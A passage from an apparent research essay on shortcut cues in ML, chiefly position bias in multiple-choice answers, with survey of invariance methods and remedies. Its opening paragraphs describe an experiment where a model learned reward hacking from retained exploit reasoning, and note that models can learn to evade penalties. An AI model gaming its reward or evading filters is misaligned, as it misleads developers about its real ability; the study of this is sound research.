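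The written reasoning probably explains this. The instruction had made the model think about exploiting the tests, often at length, before deciding on an honest solution. Filtering checked only the final code, so this reasoning stayed in the training data, and the model learned to produce it without the instruction. Once the model started thinking about an exploit, it sometimes used it.

This is the reverse of recontextualization, in which moving responses from a discouraging prompt to a permissive one made models game their reward less. Here, moving responses from an encouraging prompt to a neutral one made the model game its reward more. In both cases, the model learned to act under the new prompt somewhat as it had under the old one, regardless of how the responses scored.

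The experiment is contrived in that a developer wouldn't normally encourage exploits while generating training data. But models trained on reward often reason about exploits without encouragement, judging by Thaman's 72% figure, and a developer who keeps only their honest solutions could be training on the same kind of text. The experiment didn't test whether this happens to a noticeable degree in ordinary training. Filtering the reasoning as well might help if the filter is used only to select training examples, and not as a penalty that the model can learn to evade.

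## Should training remove order cues?

Before using shuffling, filtering or consistency training, researchers have to decide that some cue is a shortcut, and they do so on different grounds. The patterns that shortcuts rely on are usually called spurious correlations. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on these patterns and recorded why researchers objected to them. In 44% of the papers, the objection was that the pattern wouldn't hold on new data. In 36% it was that the pattern was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that using it could do harm, and in 18% that a person wouldn't use it. Some papers included more than one reason. Only 4% used the definition from statistics, under which a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other.

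That definition would rule out some useful patterns. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness helps predict the tide without causing it. Similarly, an option's position on the page doesn't make it right, but it can help predict which option is right. Whether a model should use position depends on which other test we apply, and the main candidates don't all lead to the same answer for the 70% quiz.

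### Changing the conditions

Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it fails when conditions change. "Lean towards A" fails when somebody shuffles the options, but it keeps working if the next quiz comes from the same author.

So whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends on which changes in conditions we have in mind. Bell and Wang point out that no rule holds under every possible change, since we can always imagine data in which the correlation disappears, and that researchers rarely specify which changes they mean. Leaning towards A is clearly a shortcut for a general-purpose assistant, which will be given quizzes from all kinds of sources, but it may not be one for a program that will only ever answer one publisher's quizzes.

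### Should position predict anything?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose the much stricter standard that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label. In their example, the word "amazing" in a film review usually goes with a positive opinion, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. A dataset with two labels meets their standard if both labels are equally likely given any single feature.

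In the quiz, the feature is an option's being in position A. A randomly chosen option is right 25% of the time, but the option in position A is right 70% of the time, so the quiz fails. We can determine this by counting, without guessing what quizzes the model will be given later.

Gardner and colleagues also model how such patterns get into data. Suppose a writer starts with unbiased examples, but whenever "amazing" comes with a negative label, the writer discards the example with probability *r* and draws another. The expected share of "amazing" examples with a positive label is then 1/(2 − *r*). If the writer discards half of the negative ones, that share is 67%, and collecting more examples from the same writer brings the observed share closer to 67% rather than 50%.

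More data also makes tiny biases detectable. If the right answer is at A 26% of the time, the excess over 25% is 0.7 standard deviations in a set of 1,000 questions and 7.3 in a set of 100,000. A significance test would flag the larger set, although always answering A gains only one percentage point over chance in both. A developer therefore can't use the test alone to decide which biases are worth removing.

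Gardner and colleagues concede that a system built only to classify reviews accurately should use the word "amazing" as a cue. They object when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands language. Likewise, there is reason to keep the cue in the quiz when the aim is a high score, and to remove it when the aim is to find out how much the model has learned.

### Changing only the cue

Another approach ignores how often A is right and looks at what would happen if we moved an option. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a model *f* counterfactually invariant to a property *z* if

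f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values *z* and *z′*, where X(z) is the input as it would have been with that value of the property and everything else unchanged. For the quiz, *z* is the order of the options and *f* is the option that the model chooses, not its letter. Moving "Paris" from A to C doesn't stop it being the capital of France, so an invariant model goes on choosing Paris. The verdict is the same whether the key is skewed or balanced.

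A survey, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), describes two kinds of check based on this idea. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should alter the right answer and checks whether the model's answer changes too. A change in order can serve either test. Reordering the options of a quiz is an invariance test, while turning "the doctor paid the actor" into "the actor paid the doctor" is a sensitivity test.

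Invariance can reduce accuracy. Veitch and colleagues consider a model that predicts how helpful readers will find a product review. Its predictions shouldn't depend on whether the review is favourable. Enthusiastic customers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. An invariant model has to ignore everything that enthusiasm affects, including the extra detail, even if the detail would be useful on every website.

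In their experiments on Amazon reviews, the ordinary model did worse than chance at predicting helpfulness when the link between sentiment and helpfulness was reversed. Models trained with a suitable penalty for depending on sentiment did better on the reversed data but somewhat worse on data like the training data.

Veitch and colleagues prove that this cost disappears in one case. If the cue's association with the label is what they call purely spurious, the best invariant model also has the best worst-case performance, under some further conditions, when the association is free to change. The quiz shows roughly why. Take the question on which content alone favoured B over A by 0.5 to 0.3, and suppose that the next quiz will again favour one letter 70% of the time, but it could be any letter:

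| Letter the key favours | Chance that A is right | Chance that B is right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 18% |
| B | 7.5% | 87.5% |
| C or D | 19% | 31% |

Answering B is right at least 18% of the time, while answering A can be right as rarely as 7.5% of the time. A model is therefore safer going by content if it has no information about which way the key leans, but it still does much better by answering A if it has learned that the key leans towards A.

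### Irrelevant cues and insufficient ones

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers have treated two kinds of cue as one, and they use two probabilities to distinguish them. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the right label would change if we replaced the feature. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the one in question.

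The director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. Removing the word "not", by contrast, often changes the right label, but its presence alone doesn't determine the label. A model that ignored "not" would be as wrong as one that answered "contradiction" whenever the word appeared.

The position of an option in the quiz is like the director's name, since moving an option to or from A doesn't change whether it is right. Word order within a sentence is like "not". Swapping the doctor and the actor changes what follows from the sentence, though knowing the order without the words isn't enough to tell what follows.

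Joshi and colleagues show that training affects the two kinds of cue differently. They added "!!" to the end of some MNLI sentences, made every label equally common with and without it, and trained RoBERTa on only one of the two groups. The model did about equally well on the other group. They then did the same with word overlap, the cue that HANS tests. A model trained only on pairs with high overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, particularly where the first sentence entailed the second, even though overlap did not predict the label in training.

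Their explanation is that the two groups need different knowledge. With high overlap, the model may only have to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week". With low overlap, it may have to know that northern Canada is cold. A difference in accuracy between groups is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut when a good model needs the cue.

They also tried erasing each cue from the network's internal representations. Erasing punctuation barely affected accuracy, but after they erased word overlap, accuracy fell sharply on pairs with high overlap and no entailment. We expect that erasing word order would reduce accuracy similarly, and that erasing an option's position would not reduce it as long as no option refers to another.

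### A cue can predict nothing and still matter

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses invented restaurant reviews to show that a model cannot always safely ignore a cue that predicts nothing, and that some cues it can safely ignore are predictive.

Suppose 80% of pizza reviews are favourable and 80% of sushi reviews are unfavourable. The word "pizza" then predicts a favourable review. But changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the review just as favourable, so a model judging the reviewer's opinion can safely ignore the dish.

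Now suppose that favourable reviews say "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing" equally often, and unfavourable ones say "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious" equally often. Each of these words appears equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews, so none of them predicts the opinion by itself. Yet changing any one of them reverses the opinion, and a model that ignored negation would be wrong half the time.

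Order cues come in both kinds. In the 70% quiz, the letter predicts the answer, but a model can safely ignore it. In a balanced set of sentence pairs, whether "doctor" comes before "actor" may not predict the label, but swapping the two nouns can still change it. A developer who only counted labels would find a problem in the quiz but not in the sentences, and might wrongly conclude that word order doesn't matter.

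Eisenstein recommends concentrating on cues that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change it, such as the letter in the 70% quiz. Finding these cues takes knowledge of the task, because one can tell from the data only whether a cue predicts the label. Eisenstein also shows that even in this tiny language, making every word uninformative requires an exact balance between dishes, adjectives and negations. Real text would almost never have such a balance, which is a good reason not to treat every correlation as a defect.

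### The case for removal

Often nobody chose the order in which a model sees the options during training. The training program for Laya, an open-source decision model of the System One type, keeps the options in the order the question lists them unless the user turns on shuffling. *Maya a1* (2026) quotes a warning in the program's code that "the model can learn a position prior", meaning a preference for options in certain positions. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Laya changed 30.6% of its answers when the options were shuffled, the highest figure among five models trained for such decisions. The default setting may be partly responsible, but Laya was also right only 40.7% of the time, and models change more answers when they are unsure.

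A stronger argument is that anyone who controls the order can steer the answer. A seller might arrange a list of products so that an agent picks the seller's own. Liu and colleagues measured something close to this risk by counting a question as right only if the model answered it correctly in every order they tried. Under this rule, ten decision models lost between 13.5% and 64.2% of their average accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

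The damage grows when a model makes several decisions in a row. Mammoth, a model with 27 billion weights, was the most robust of the ten in the earlier tests. On web tasks, it kept 88.8% of its average success rate at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth.

This measure is demanding, especially for longer lists, because Liu and colleagues tried as many orders as there were options. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 44.2% with 151. The drop is partly due to the harder test, since the API had to be right in all 151 orders instead of 4.

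There is less evidence that removing order cues makes agents more useful. Huang and colleagues used Runoff, their order-invariant method, to make a computer-use agent's choices on 316 tasks. The agent completed 27 tasks instead of 21 with one model, and 14 instead of 9 with another. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance. Runoff also changes how the model compares the options, so removing order cues may not account for all of the improvement.

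Removing order cues also makes scores a better measure of ability. A model that always answers A gets 70% on the skewed quiz, even if it can't work out any of the answers. Opponents of changing training can reply that testers only have to shuffle the test, but shuffling leaves the habit of answering A in place, and on a shuffled quiz that habit makes the model wrong more often.

### The case for keeping order cues

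Order is often evidence, as when a speaker tells events in sequence or a search engine puts its best result first. Training that suppresses order cues indiscriminately can destroy a model's ability to use this evidence. Gupta and colleagues found a similar problem with stated hints, where correct hints lost about as much influence as incorrect ones.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue more broadly against removing correlations from data. They start with four training phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets the standard of Gardner and colleagues. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

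Balancing pairs of words as well could leave a model with nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this using XOR, in which the answer is 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they match, so only the pair predicts it. To balance the pairs, we would have to repeat each one with the opposite answer, and then the pairs would not predict the answer either. The same happens in any dataset once we balance every combination of features. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some amount of balancing would remove all the shortcuts and keep enough to learn from.

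They also doubt that we should want such a dataset. When people are asked who the president of the United States is, they normally name the current one, unless the conversation is about another year or a television series. They also assume that someone who receives a gift is happy. These defaults are sometimes wrong, but nobody could understand ordinary language without them, and perfectly balanced data would stop a model from learning them.

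This is a weak argument against shuffling the options of a quiz. Shuffling keeps the words in the options and the facts about presidents or gifts, and removes only the information that the quiz's author likes to put the right answer at A. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some shortcuts and help models generalise, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default can do harm. Their argument is much stronger against removing cues like "not" or "amazing", which are part of what a text means.

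One of their alternatives is to let a model decline to answer. They suspect that forcing a model to choose encourages it to rely on weak cues. They gave RoBERTa a review that said only that the film, to the writer's "great surprise", had turned out differently than expected. RoBERTa labelled the review positive with 99.99% confidence.

Letting the model decline wouldn't fix the skewed quiz, though. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a blank scores zero. On the question above, A is right 75% of the time, so answering A earns half a point on average, and training would still reward the model for using the letter. Guessing stops beating a blank only when somebody shuffles the options, because the best guess, B, is then right half the time and averages zero.

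Jiao and colleagues trained a second network to choose a good order, and they think position bias can be put to use. A defender of removal can reply that this works only for someone who controls the order, and that the network is partly meant to stop the original order from affecting the answer, which makes it closer to a remedy for order cues than a reason to leave them alone. Still, the work suggests that retraining the model isn't always necessary, and that a developer who knows about a bias might be able to use it. The developer would have to train another network, though, probably again for each new model.

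### Case by case

Whether to remove an order cue depends mostly on whether swapping the order changes the right answer and whether the order will be a reliable cue when people use the model. Where to apply the remedy depends on who can do it with the least effort and how well they can guarantee that it works.

| What is in order | Does swapping change the right answer? | Will the order be reliable in use? | Where the remedy belongs |
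|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | No, unless one refers to others, as "all of the above" does | Seldom, because it comes from a writer's habit or a page layout | Training, to avoid teaching a preference; architecture, for a guarantee; otherwise the user can shuffle |
| Two responses before a judge | No, unless one replies to the other | No, because the user or a program sets it | With the user, who can run both orders |
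| Premises | No, if each can stand alone | Sometimes in textbooks, rarely in unsolved problems | Training on shuffled copies |
| Narrated events | Often, because order suggests timing | Usually, unless words such as "earlier" override it | No removal; training should teach the exceptions |
| Ranked search results | Not the facts, but it can change which source deserves more trust | Only if something useful determined the ranking | With the user, who can state how the list was sorted or shuffle it |
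| Worked examples | No, if they are independent | No, because each user arranges them differently | With the user, who can vary the order and the answers |
| Training examples | No, but it can change what the network learns | Not applicable, because the model never sees this order in use | The training procedure, with fresh shuffles as the default |

The case for removing order cues is clearest for answer options, but shuffling the training data may not be enough. Liu and colleagues trained a decision model with 1.7 billion weights on 891,107 examples, with the right answers spread evenly across positions. The model still depended on the order of the options, and reshuffling each question's options every epoch made little difference. Since the data already had no overall skew towards any position, the remaining sensitivity probably came from how the network processes a list.

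Changing the architecture worked much better. Tree attention, which is similar to set-based prompting, removed order sensitivity completely. When Liu and colleagues trained the model with tree attention from the start, it matched the ordinary model's average accuracy. Adding tree attention afterwards without retraining lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. Geirhos and colleagues similarly note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors all over a picture, could not have used the location shortcut in the stars and moons example.

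People who use a commercial model usually can't change its architecture, but they can average its answers over several orderings of the input. Lin and colleagues say this consistently reduces position bias but takes more computation.

When a judge compares two responses, the user can run it in both orders and average the scores, which takes one extra run. This is more reliable than counting on the judge to be unbiased. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports position bias in every reward model tested, including very strong ones. In multiple-choice tests, one model strongly favoured the last position and the others favoured the first. Removing the parts of the models' internal representations that encoded position reduced the bias in many cases but didn't eliminate it.

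Premises can be reordered like answer options, because a valid conclusion stays valid in any order, and training on shuffled copies raised accuracy in both orders. But real problems often mix premises with events, whose order can matter, so a developer has to check which sentences can move before adding shuffled copies to the training data.

The main reason not to train a model to ignore order everywhere is that the order of sentences in a story can show which event came first. A developer who trains on reordered options and premises could add sensitivity tests on stories to the usual invariance tests, to check that the model still uses order to identify the earlier event. Passing the invariance tests alone would be weak evidence of success, because a model that ignored order altogether would also pass them.

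Search results are harder to classify. Li and colleagues treat retrieved documents and answer options alike, and hold that a model's performance should ideally be stable whatever the order of either. That is reasonable when one document contains the answer and the rest are irrelevant. But when two documents contradict each other and the search engine ranks by reliability, a model that ignores the order ignores evidence about which document to believe.

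A model can't always tell how a list was sorted, but the user often can. Explaining the sorting in the prompt would therefore help more than training the model to trust or distrust the first item in general. Training could then teach the model to use that explanation, using some lists sorted by reliability and others arranged at random. Yang and Yeung's results with sources that stated their own reliability suggest that a model can learn something like this, though nobody in these studies tried it on ranked lists.

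The user has most of the control over order cues in worked examples. If the examples are independent, the user can reorder them without changing the right answer to the final question. But if the right answer to every example is A, reordering won't remove the pattern, so the user also has to vary which letter is correct.

The order of training examples needs a separate decision because changing a prompt can't affect it. Du and colleagues put the examples that contained telltale words first, last or in random places. Their loss curves show which examples are easier to learn, but not which order produces the better model. Fresh shuffles are a sensible default, and a developer who suspects that a particular order would help can train a model each way and compare the two on data from changed conditions.
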